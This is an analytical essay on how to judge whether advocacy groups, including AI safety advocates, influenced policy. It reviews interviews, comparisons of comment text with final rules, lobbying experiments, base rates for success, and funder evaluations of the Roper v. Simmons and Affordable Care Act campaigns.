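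Interviewers also tend to reach their own contacts or people the advocacy group suggests, and these witnesses often share a source. If five of them credit the group because they all read the same article, the evaluator has little more evidence than the article provides. Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* recommends tracking where experts' evidence comes from, which would reveal the shared source.

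### The 2023 statement on AI risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Someone who works in communications later asked people in Washington what had set off the rise in political interest in AI safety, and reported that a large majority named the statement.

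This is mildly encouraging for the statement's organisers, but it is an anecdote about an unknown number of people, who may have been the questioner's own contacts. People who follow AI safety closely are more likely than the average congressional aide to remember the statement. The wording of the question also implied that something in particular had set off the interest. This may have favoured the statement as an answer, because a short text with famous signatories comes to mind more easily than months of news about chatbots.

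The statement did not start political interest in AI. Two weeks earlier, on 16 May, the Senate had held the first of a series of hearings on AI oversight, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and an open letter later that month had called for a pause in training more powerful systems. The statement may have increased political interest in AI, or made extinction a more respectable subject.

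Bellwether interviews in early 2023 and again that summer could have tested whether the statement raised interest. Hearing transcripts are a partial substitute, because they record what senators said at the time and do not depend on memory. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six hearings from the Senate series, but only one took place before the statement, so they provide almost no baseline. Even if the statement did raise interest, an evaluator would still have to connect that interest to a particular policy.

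### Seventeen interviews about AI companies

Wei and colleagues asked experts more systematically how AI companies influence US policy for general-purpose AI. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Only two were with people from government, a current and a former congressional staffer. Five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals. They sought a range of ideological backgrounds but did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

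The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. She or he then showed the interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most, whether any were missing and what examples there were. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. These were the channels that came up most often:

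| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
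| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but they do not measure how much policy changed through each. Several interviewees, for example, described public relations campaigns but could not say how well they worked. Because the interviewees had a list of channels, some may have endorsed ones they would not have thought of themselves. A bellwether interview avoids this by asking open questions first. The gap between 15 and 13 means little in such a small, non-random sample.

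Most of the interviewees came from organisations that often compete with companies for officials' attention. Founders Pledge ranks such rivals as the best witnesses. But critics of industry may have reason to portray it as powerful, as opponents of regulation may with safety advocates. However, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, which makes simple exaggeration less likely.

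The specific examples are more informative than the counts, but they also need checking. Two experts separately brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied to exempt it from requirements in the EU AI Act. Bloomberg had already reported on his lobbying in 2023, so both experts may have been relying on that coverage. Another interviewee said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. If so, a list of meetings is poor evidence that either companies or safety advocates had influence.

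Newer research on AI companies relies less on interviews. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles published around major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 27 established patterns of capture. This method depends on reporters' choices instead of an interviewer's choice of contacts, and reporters also rely on sources with motives.

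Recent surveys of policymakers mostly don't measure whether advocacy influenced them. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides surveyed supported a mix of federal and state rules for AI. The result was almost identical for both parties, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, had changed the aides' minds. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) includes decision makers' accounts of their own influence. A policymaker at an AI research institute, identified as Alex, reported having minimal influence within the organisation. But Alex's job is to generate policy options, and officials elsewhere could adopt one without Alex knowing.

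## Comparing submissions with the text of rules

Advocacy groups often put their requests in writing, and governments publish the rules they adopt, so an evaluator can compare the two without relying on anyone's memory. Preference attainment measures how close the final policy is to what a group asked for. Text matching searches later drafts for the group's wording.

### Preference attainment

To measure preference attainment, the evaluator places each group's request and the final policy on the same scale. Suppose a draft law gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious accident. A safety group asks for 3 days, an industry association asks for 30, and the final law says 10. The law is 7 days from the safety group's request and 20 days from the association's. On a scale from 3 to 30 days, the safety group scores 74% and the association 26%.

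The scores depend heavily on what each group asked for. If the safety group had asked for 10 days because it expected nothing better, it would have scored 100% for the same law. Measuring movement from the draft avoids this problem, since the deadline moved five days in the group's direction whether it asked for 3 days or 10. But this measure misses a group's success in blocking changes it opposes. If the association would otherwise have got the deadline extended from 15 days to 20 and the safety group prevented this, the group gained five days although the deadline never moved.

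Many requests don't fit on a numerical scale. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying coalitions in US rulemaking, instead codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. Such scores favour groups that ask for little. According to *When Will They Listen?*, which covers US rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests less often. A group could therefore raise its success rate by dropping its most ambitious proposals.

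Researchers can score submissions by averaging each organisation's answers to rating questions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) does this for 505 responses from organisations in the EU to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The consultation asked respondents to rate the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Across six such ratings, the estimated mean was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Businesses were also less worried about AI's risks, scoring 3.92 against 4.60 for NGOs.

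These figures describe what the groups wanted. Tallberg and colleagues did not test who got it, and the scores would be a poor basis for such a test. Nearly everyone called the requirements important, so if the law were strict, almost every group would appear successful, whether or not its lobbying had any effect. The Commission also wrote the questions, so it was already considering these requirements before any group endorsed them in the consultation.

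A group's apparent position can also depend on which source the evaluator uses. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 submissions on the planned EU rules that contained both survey answers and free text. They used a language model to score how much concern about safety each text expressed. The scores barely correlated with the same respondents' survey answers (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Relative to their survey answers, business associations expressed more concern in their texts, and public authorities expressed less. Part of the mismatch probably arose because the scores were based on discussion of safety risks, while the survey measured how worried respondents were. Even so, an evaluator could reach different verdicts on the same association and law depending on the source. Repeating the analysis would not reveal the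 problem, since five runs of the model gave nearly identical scores.

### Text matching in US rulemaking

Text matching works best when the evaluator has a draft, a comment on it and the final version. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that if activists raise a concern missing from the draft, and the final policy addresses it, their pressure may have mattered.

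Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, made such comparisons on a very large scale. Their dataset, published in November 2026, contains 42.3 million public comments and the rules of 44 US agencies from 2016 to 2026. They used language models to divide rules into provisions and comments into separate claims, and then to link the two. From the linked material they drew 1,000 sets, each consisting of a comment, the proposed provision (if there was one) and the final provision. A model sorted the sets into four categories:

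| Category | What happened | Share of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | The final rule uses specific wording from the comment that the proposal lacked | 13.8% |
| Responsive | The agency addresses the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| Topic only | The comment and the rule share a subject, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Opposed | The agency rejects the suggestion | 35.4% |

Uptake was more common in provisions that agencies added after the proposal than in provisions they modified. Of the 200 added provisions, 26.0% showed direct uptake and 32.0% showed a response in the agency's own words, compared with 10.8% and 11.8% of the 800 modified provisions. The difference is plausible because an agency writing a new provision has no earlier wording of its own to keep.

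The 13.8% covers only comments that the models had linked to a provision the agency modified or added, so it is not the success rate of comments in general. The sample leaves out requests to change provisions that stayed the same, and agencies left more than six times as many provisions unchanged as they modified.

One person checked 70 of the sets without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with 80% of the model's 51 direct-uptake labels, or 86% counting close paraphrases, but also found borrowed language in most of the 19 sets that the model had put in other categories. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the model does not inflate the rate of uptake. It may miss many cases. But the reviewer may have been too generous, since the researchers had highlighted the words that each comment shared with the rule. Either way, the check gives little reason to trust the model's distinction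 between direct uptake and the other categories.

One of the study's strongest candidates for direct uptake shows that a match can mislead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a restricted area of airspace. A commenter argued that temporary flight restrictions would be more suitable, since the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited the area's use to 36 days a year. The comment may have prompted the FAA to make the figure binding, but the commenter was describing planned use, so the number probably came from the FAA or from whoever intended to use the airspace. Text matching counts the comment as a success, even though preference attainment would count it mostly as a failure because the commenter didn't get temporary restrictions.

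Agencies also revise a great deal without prompting from commenters. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 12,243 obligations that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 29 rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, so most of the revisions were to ones that nobody mentioned. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, lawsuits, statutory deadlines and the agency's second thoughts drove most revisions. A group that asks the EPA to change an obligation therefore has about a 50% chance of seeing some revision even if the agency never reads its comment.

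Matching can also understate influence, because a few words may change what a company has to do. Fan and Yao used software to compare the proposed and final versions of 116 obligations that had drawn many comments. The software classed 58 as merely edited, while human readers classed 15 that way. Influence before the draft is even harder to detect. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research showing that organised interests shape rules both before and during the formal comment stage. If a group's wording is already in the proposal, comparing the proposal with the final rule will not reveal that influence.

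### Comments on AI policy

The largest study of evidence in comments on US AI policy covers what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and individuals cited the fewest. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Businesses relied mostly on websites. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

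These findings do not show that universities had more influence than businesses. An official can read a well-sourced comment and reject it, and Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. The researchers could not test influence because many of the consultations had not led to a regulation they could compare with the comments. They also did not examine what each citation was for. The number of studies an advocacy group sends to an agency measures only the group's own work, since the agency may have ignored all of them.

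*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares what governments did with the comments they received in a US consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download (326 comments), an Australian one on responsible AI (510) and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap (73). Colombia published its final roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after comments closed. The ministry said it had incorporated relevant contributions, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the roadmap kept the structure and content of the draft. The lack of visible changes is better evidence than the speed that the comments had little effect, since officials can read 73 responses in a few days.

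Australia's interim response linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design AI safeguards, and answered particular submissions. The US report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had affected it. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, and the US evidence is too thin to support it, because the government could have used some comments without saying so in the report.

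### Why agreement is not causation

A rule may closely match a group's request because the official already held the same view. A minister who has promised to make AI companies report accidents will probably accept a submission that asks for this, but she would have required the reports anyway. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, similarly argues that a rule that suits companies does not by itself prove that they captured the regulator.

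The group and the official may also have copied the same source, such as an international standard, another country's law or a well-known academic paper. Phrases such as "human oversight" are so common in AI policy that finding one in both a submission and a rule is almost no evidence of where the official found it.

Sometimes the government influences the group. Advocates talk to officials and see leaked drafts, and they prefer to ask for things they can get. If a group hears that a ministry is planning a reporting duty, it may publicly call for one and later count it as a win. Good contacts can therefore make a group's record look better even if it never changes anyone's mind. Six recommendations from the think tank RAND match the 2023 US executive order on AI, and anyone who credits RAND for those parts of the order has to consider all of these possibilities.

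### What makes a match strong evidence

Dated drafts help to establish who wrote what first. Suppose a reporting clause is missing from a draft of 1 March, a group sends its text on 10 March, and the clause appears in a draft of 20 March. The group's text could have been the source, and the evaluator only has to look for other causes within that 19-day period. With only the final law, she might have to examine a period of two years. US rulemaking usually provides a public proposal and a file of dated comments. Executive orders do not go through this process, so she may need emails or leaked drafts to trace their wording.

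An odd definition is much stronger evidence than a stock phrase, which the drafters could have found anywhere, because unusual wording helps to exclude a shared source. A copied mistake, such as a reference to the wrong section of a law, is stronger still, because two people are unlikely to make it independently. Before relying on any phrase, the evaluator should search for it in earlier laws, reports and other groups' submissions.

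Matching wording shows where a clause came from, but the agency might have written a similar clause without the submission. If the clause contradicts the agency's earlier public position, that is better evidence that it would not have. Suppose an agency publicly defends a 15-day deadline for reporting accidents and calls anything shorter unworkable. A group then submits data showing that companies already report such accidents to their insurers within three days. If the agency adopts a three-day deadline and cites the data, its earlier preference cannot explain the change.

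Concessions like this may be uncommon. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with, but only 2.6% of those they disagreed with. Agencies write their responses to comments after reading them, so these figures do not distinguish comments that changed an agency's mind from comments it already agreed with. To tell them apart, an evaluator can compare the agency's response with the reasons it gave in its original proposal.

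A dated, distinctive match on a point that the agency had previously resisted is nearly conclusive evidence that the group influenced the rule. However, someone else could still have forced the concession. For example, if the White House had ordered the agency to shorten the deadline, the agency might have borrowed the group's wording and data to justify the change.

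## Experiments and statistical studies of policy influence

Experiments can estimate what officials would have done, on average, without a group's advocacy, which a single case cannot show. Researchers randomly choose which officials receive a briefing or a request and compare them with those who don't. Few advocates will randomize their lobbying on a law, so most experiments measure smaller things, such as meetings, public statements and the choices of city governments. For national legislation, the best evidence comes from statistical studies that follow many issues at once.

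### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether research findings change what governments do. At a 2016 convention in Brazil for newly elected and re-elected mayors, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities, reached someone in 81% of them, and asked whether the municipality sent reminder letters.

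In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents said yes. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Because 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points on average across all invited mayors. This figure is more useful for a group that can invite officials but cannot make them attend.

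Conditions favoured adoption because the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, Brazilian mayors have a great deal of personal power over local policy, and an organisation they trusted hosted the session. The study relied on officials' reports of what their municipality did, although mayors and tax staff gave similar answers. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

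A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials measured beliefs about early-childhood programmes. Officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The experiment measured beliefs within minutes of officials seeing the result, and nobody had to spend public money on the programme.

### US cities and their own trials

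Officials may believe a finding and still not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a change to a government message, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. The cities had helped design the changes, which were cheap and had already overcome any political obstacles.

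The cities later adopted 27% of the changes they had tested. The trial results made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that appeared to do harm. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 such cases (67%), but adopted only 6 of 52 messages that were entirely new (12%). Academics and behavioural specialists had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

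DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A department that sends a letter every month can easily change the wording, but a new letter needs someone to take it over after the trial. Cities were not randomly assigned to old or new messages, so another difference between the trials could explain the gap. However, the gap was similar when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

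Other studies in the review found adoption rates from zero to 54%. The highest rate was the share of 633 policies tried regionally in China that were then rolled out nationally. A lower rate, 24%, was the share of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency that reached more than a million people. An average of these rates would mean little because they measure such different things.

### Access to members of Congress

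Advocacy groups often report meetings with senior officials as achievements. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donations help people get such meetings. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 offices in the US House of Representatives, asking them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO Action told 64 offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the other 127 only that they were concerned constituents.

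| Most senior person the office offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Chance of so large a gap if the label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The word "donors" mainly affected whom the visitors met and had little or no effect on whether they got a meeting. The gap in access to senior officials is based on 19 meetings, so its size is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone.

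The experiment provides almost no evidence about any effect on the bill itself. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several were from offices that had never answered the emails. Congress never voted on the bill.

The finding may not extend to other kinds of access either. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors did better. This may be because the law obliges officials to answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

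### Lobbyists, staff and legislators' positions

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether information from a lobbyist changes a legislator's public position. In a Southern state legislature in 2016, they randomly assigned members of the lower house to a citizen advocate for veterans, to a staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus or to neither. The advocate and the staffer offered the same information, on four bills picked at random for each legislator from a set of 16.

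Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills in the control group, 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer. By chance, the staffer was assigned a different mix of bills, and adjusting for this reduced the staffer's advantage over the control group from about ten percentage points to four. An earlier trial in the same legislature had found an effect of about five points. Adam Zelizer, who described his research in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, gave the briefings in that trial himself while working for a caucus.

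These results favour placing experts on legislative staffs over using them as lobbyists. But the 2016 comparison involved one advocate and one staffer, so the difference could just as easily be due to their personalities as to their jobs.

In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a Northern state about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The lobbying had no detectable effect, but so few legislators tweeted (seven at most in any group) that the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. In two of the three, the control group also received the request to tweet, so those two test only the effect of adding a research summary.

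These three experiments also excluded party leaders, and the last excluded key committee leaders too. In the first, the lobbyist needed to contact the leaders and could not risk having them assigned to a control group. The experiments therefore measured influence over ordinary members, who have the least power to decide whether a bill gets a vote.

Camp and colleagues cite mixed results from other experiments. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In another, lobbying legislators' aides raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

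### Two experiments about AI

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others gave neutral facts, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar or attended one (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

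*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that outreach gets more attention when an issue is new. But clicking a link takes little effort, and a legislator may click because she disagrees.

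Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, came closer to policy with an experiment that randomly assigned senior civil servants in Pakistan to workshops on AI. The training made them more willing to adopt AI and affected how much money they allocated to digitisation. Some also received material from campaigners for fairness in AI, which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the money they allocated. This is evidence that warnings about AI can change officials' decisions. But the decisions were about whether government should use AI, and a civil servant who becomes warier of buying a system may have no view on how to regulate the company that built it.

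### From a meeting to a law

These studies measure different steps on the way to a policy: attention, access, belief, public support and adoption. An effect on one step does not guarantee an effect on the next, because each has its own obstacles. In the congressional experiment, describing the visitors as donors produced about 13 extra senior-level meetings per 100 offices. If one in ten of those meetings won a cosponsor, the bill would gain about 1.3 cosponsors per 100 offices, and party leaders could still keep it from a vote.

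Beliefs can fail to become policy for other reasons. The US cities had local evidence about changes they had helped to design, and still dropped most of the changes that worked. In a legislature, opponents, budgets and elections are further obstacles. But a campaign can also affect a law without any visible effect on the earlier steps, for instance by persuading one committee chair whom an experiment left out.

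A trial of whether advocacy gets laws passed would need a very large sample. If a typical campaign raised a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 bills with a campaign and 385 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the true effect were half a percentage point, they would need about 150,000 of each.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

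Political scientists have instead compared winners and losers across many real issues. A fair sample is hard to find because journalists and scholars tend to choose famous cases. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues selected organisations from the reports that US lobbying organisations must file, with the most active being the most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid for social workers' services in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

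Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. According to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Money may have more effect on policy than the study's results indicate. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that rich and poor groups were usually on the same side of an issue, so one side seldom had all the money. Groups may also spend most on the fights they expect to lose, which would hide any benefit of spending. The study covers only issues that already had a lobbyist. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money does get groups into the policy debate, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda.

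Comparisons without random assignment can also exaggerate influence, because groups often lobby people who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. The study uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts and, with a statistical model of voting in Congress, estimates that lobbying has modest effects.

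### Why a small effect can pay

The billions that companies spend on lobbying suggest that it sometimes works, but it can be profitable even if it rarely does. The economist Karam Kang studied energy legislation in the US Congress of 2007–2008, using a model in which interest groups on both sides decide how much to spend. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on the chance that a provision became law, but was still profitable on average because the provisions were worth so much to the companies.

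Suppose a tax provision is worth $500 million to an industry, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. The expected gain is $2.5 million, or two and a half times the cost of the lobbying, even though the lobbying has only a 1 in 200 chance of changing the outcome.

The same arithmetic can justify a campaign for a safety rule that is unlikely to succeed, provided the rule is worth a great deal. A company can estimate the value of a tax provision from its own accounts, but the value of an AI safety rule depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the rule would reduce that risk. A group also cannot confirm a half-point effect from its own record, since even a busy one may run only a few dozen campaigns.

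### Base rates for a case study of AI policy

An evaluator needs a starting probability before weighing the documents and interviews in a case. In the Washington study, about 40% of campaigns ended in a policy change. For a broad federal issue, this is a rough guide to P₁, the chance of success with the work. The probability should be lower for a particular bill or clause, because any of several bills can settle the same issue. A group that wants to block change should expect to succeed more often than not.

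The contribution of one group, P₁ − P₀, is harder to estimate. The experiments on legislators' positions found effects between zero and about 12 percentage points, and the New Hampshire experiment on a smoking bill found an effect of eight. The effect on whether a law passes will usually be smaller. Five points seems a fairly generous starting figure for one group. If a group's work raised the chance of success from 35% to 40%, that work was decisive in only one in eight of its wins. An evaluator should require strong evidence, such as a drafter's email, before crediting the group with a win.

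The US cities' record also suggests that an agency is more likely to adopt a change to something it already does, such as an extra question on an existing reporting form, than a new process that needs its own staff. Letters about parking fines differ greatly from AI law, so this evidence should shift the estimate only modestly.

AI may differ from these older subjects in ways that could raise or lower the estimate. The issue is new and many legislators have no settled position on it, so they may be easier to persuade than on taxes or abortion. Expertise is also scarce. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on a "dearth of technical talent" in Congress, particularly on the right. One capable adviser may therefore make more difference than in health policy, where an office could easily find another.

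But attention to AI has also attracted competitors. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in a single year, according to Transformer. With so many bills available, a legislator who wants a reporting requirement can copy one from another state, so the group that first suggested it to her may have made little difference.

A new model or a serious accident can change officials' minds within weeks, and a campaign that happens to be running at the time will look effective. The campaign may still have mattered if it had a workable policy draft ready when officials wanted one. To judge whether it did, an evaluator would need to know how soon someone else could have supplied a draft.

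Finally, there are few earlier AI laws to count, so the starting figures have to come from other subjects. This calls for a wide range around the five points, perhaps from near zero to 15, and for checking whether the conclusion about a campaign is the same at both ends.

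## Evaluations of funded advocacy in other fields

Foundations that fund advocacy sometimes hire evaluators to find out whether it worked. The Atlantic Philanthropies hired them for a campaign to influence the US Supreme Court and for a much larger one to pass health care reform. Both campaigns succeeded, and the evaluators of each thought the advocates had helped. These findings could justify an estimate higher than the five percentage points that fit the experiments, but only if the evaluators would have reached a different conclusion about a campaign that had no effect.

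### The juvenile death penalty

Several foundations gave more than $2 million to a campaign to influence a court ruling, a "final push" that lasted about nine months. Patton (2008), in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the ruling, but did not name the case. The campaigners had kept a low profile to avoid arousing opponents, and they feared that publicity would endanger later work. They and their funders therefore agreed to circulate the full evaluation only on paper and only among themselves.

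The case was probably Roper v. Simmons, in which the Court voted five to four in March 2005 to end the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Righting Wrongs Ending Death Penalty* mentions the foundation's support for the Roper campaign, and the Court heard the case nine months after accepting it, which matches Patton's account. Conner and Williams's history of the campaign gives a somewhat different budget from Patton's, putting the grants from the three main funders at $1.55 million.

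Patton used the general elimination method, from the philosopher Michael Scriven. As Scriven (2008) describes it, the investigator first lists everything that could cause an event of this kind. For each possible cause, she writes its modus operandi, the chain of events that must have occurred if that cause was at work. She then checks the facts of the case and rules out every cause whose chain is incomplete. Whatever remains is the cause, and if several remain, they are joint causes. When Scriven studied aid to very poor farmers in East Africa, he looked for more than a dozen other explanations for their rise in welfare, including good weather, higher milk prices and money from relatives working elsewhere. The method is in effect a series of hoop tests and shares their weaknesses. TASO's *General Elimination theory briefing* notes that very little has been published on the method.

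Patton interviewed 45 people, including the lawyers who had argued each side, and read hundreds of documents. The two main rival explanations were that the justices had decided purely on the law and their own prior views, and that outside influences other than the final push had mattered more. He judged that the preponderance of the evidence supported neither.

If the case was Roper, the public record gives more support to both rival explanations. Four justices already favoured a ban on the juvenile death penalty, so the campaign needed only one of the two swing voters, Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor. In 2002, in Atkins v. Virginia, the Court had banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, citing the number of states that no longer allowed it. Missouri's supreme court had then applied the same reasoning to Christopher Simmons, who had committed murder at 17. Juries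 and judges had also been sentencing fewer juveniles to death since 1999, a decline that remained after researchers adjusted for the murder rate and for adult death sentences, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Research Shows Significant Decline in Death Sentences for Juveniles*. Steven Drizin, a law professor who took part in the campaign, said in the Juvenile Law Center's *Roper v. Simmons Ten Years Later* that the campaigners had played a role in some of the favourable developments and had simply benefited from others.

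The campaigners' best evidence of impact concerns state laws. In Atkins the Court had counted the states that banned a punishment, so the campaigners tried to get more states to ban the juvenile death penalty. On 3 March 2004 the governors of Wyoming and South Dakota both signed bans. South Dakota's lower house had passed its bill by only two votes, and one campaigner recalled that student lobbyists had changed two legislators' minds. The Supreme Court later counted 30 states against the practice, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Roper v. Simmons, 03-633, and Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma v. Leavitt, 02-1472*. Without these two, it would have counted 28. But the coalition had been planning its state work since 2002, and both governors signed within about two months of the Court accepting the case, so the earlier organising contributed more to the laws than the final push did. No one knows whether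 Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, would have voted differently with 28 states.

Elimination could not answer that question even with better evidence. Scriven points out that his method makes no reference to counterfactuals. It looks for what actually caused an event, so if the outcome was overdetermined, a campaign can pass every test without having had any counterfactual impact. Patton's verdict would also be true whether the campaign had raised the chance of winning from 40% to 80% or from 85% to 95%, though the first increase is worth four times as much as the second. Patton concedes that the justices deliberated in private and that outsiders can only speculate about what swayed them until they or their clerks talk.

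### Health Care for America Now

Health Care for America Now (HCAN) was a coalition of trade unions and progressive groups that campaigned for what became the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. It raised more than $47 million, including $26.5 million from The Atlantic Philanthropies. Most of its field budget went to existing state-level groups, which organised voters to press their own members of Congress.

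Atlantic hired two consultants to evaluate the campaign before the bill passed. They read HCAN's documents and interviewed nearly 70 people. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign* is a redacted version of their report. The consultants credited HCAN's statement of shared principles with holding the coalition together and found that its state partners had gained skills and contacts. They thought its paid advertising, which took 42% of the money, had done little overall.

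In *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, Soskis drew on this evaluation and 36 interviews of his own. He found that people were sure about the effect of the outside campaign as a whole but unsure about the effects of its parts. Doneg McDonough of HCAN told him that reform could not have passed without outside groups, but that beyond that "it gets a little fuzzy". Most of the people who were sure about the whole campaign had worked on it or funded it. The effects of the parts matter more to a donor, who decides whether to fund one more group and seldom whether the whole movement should exist.

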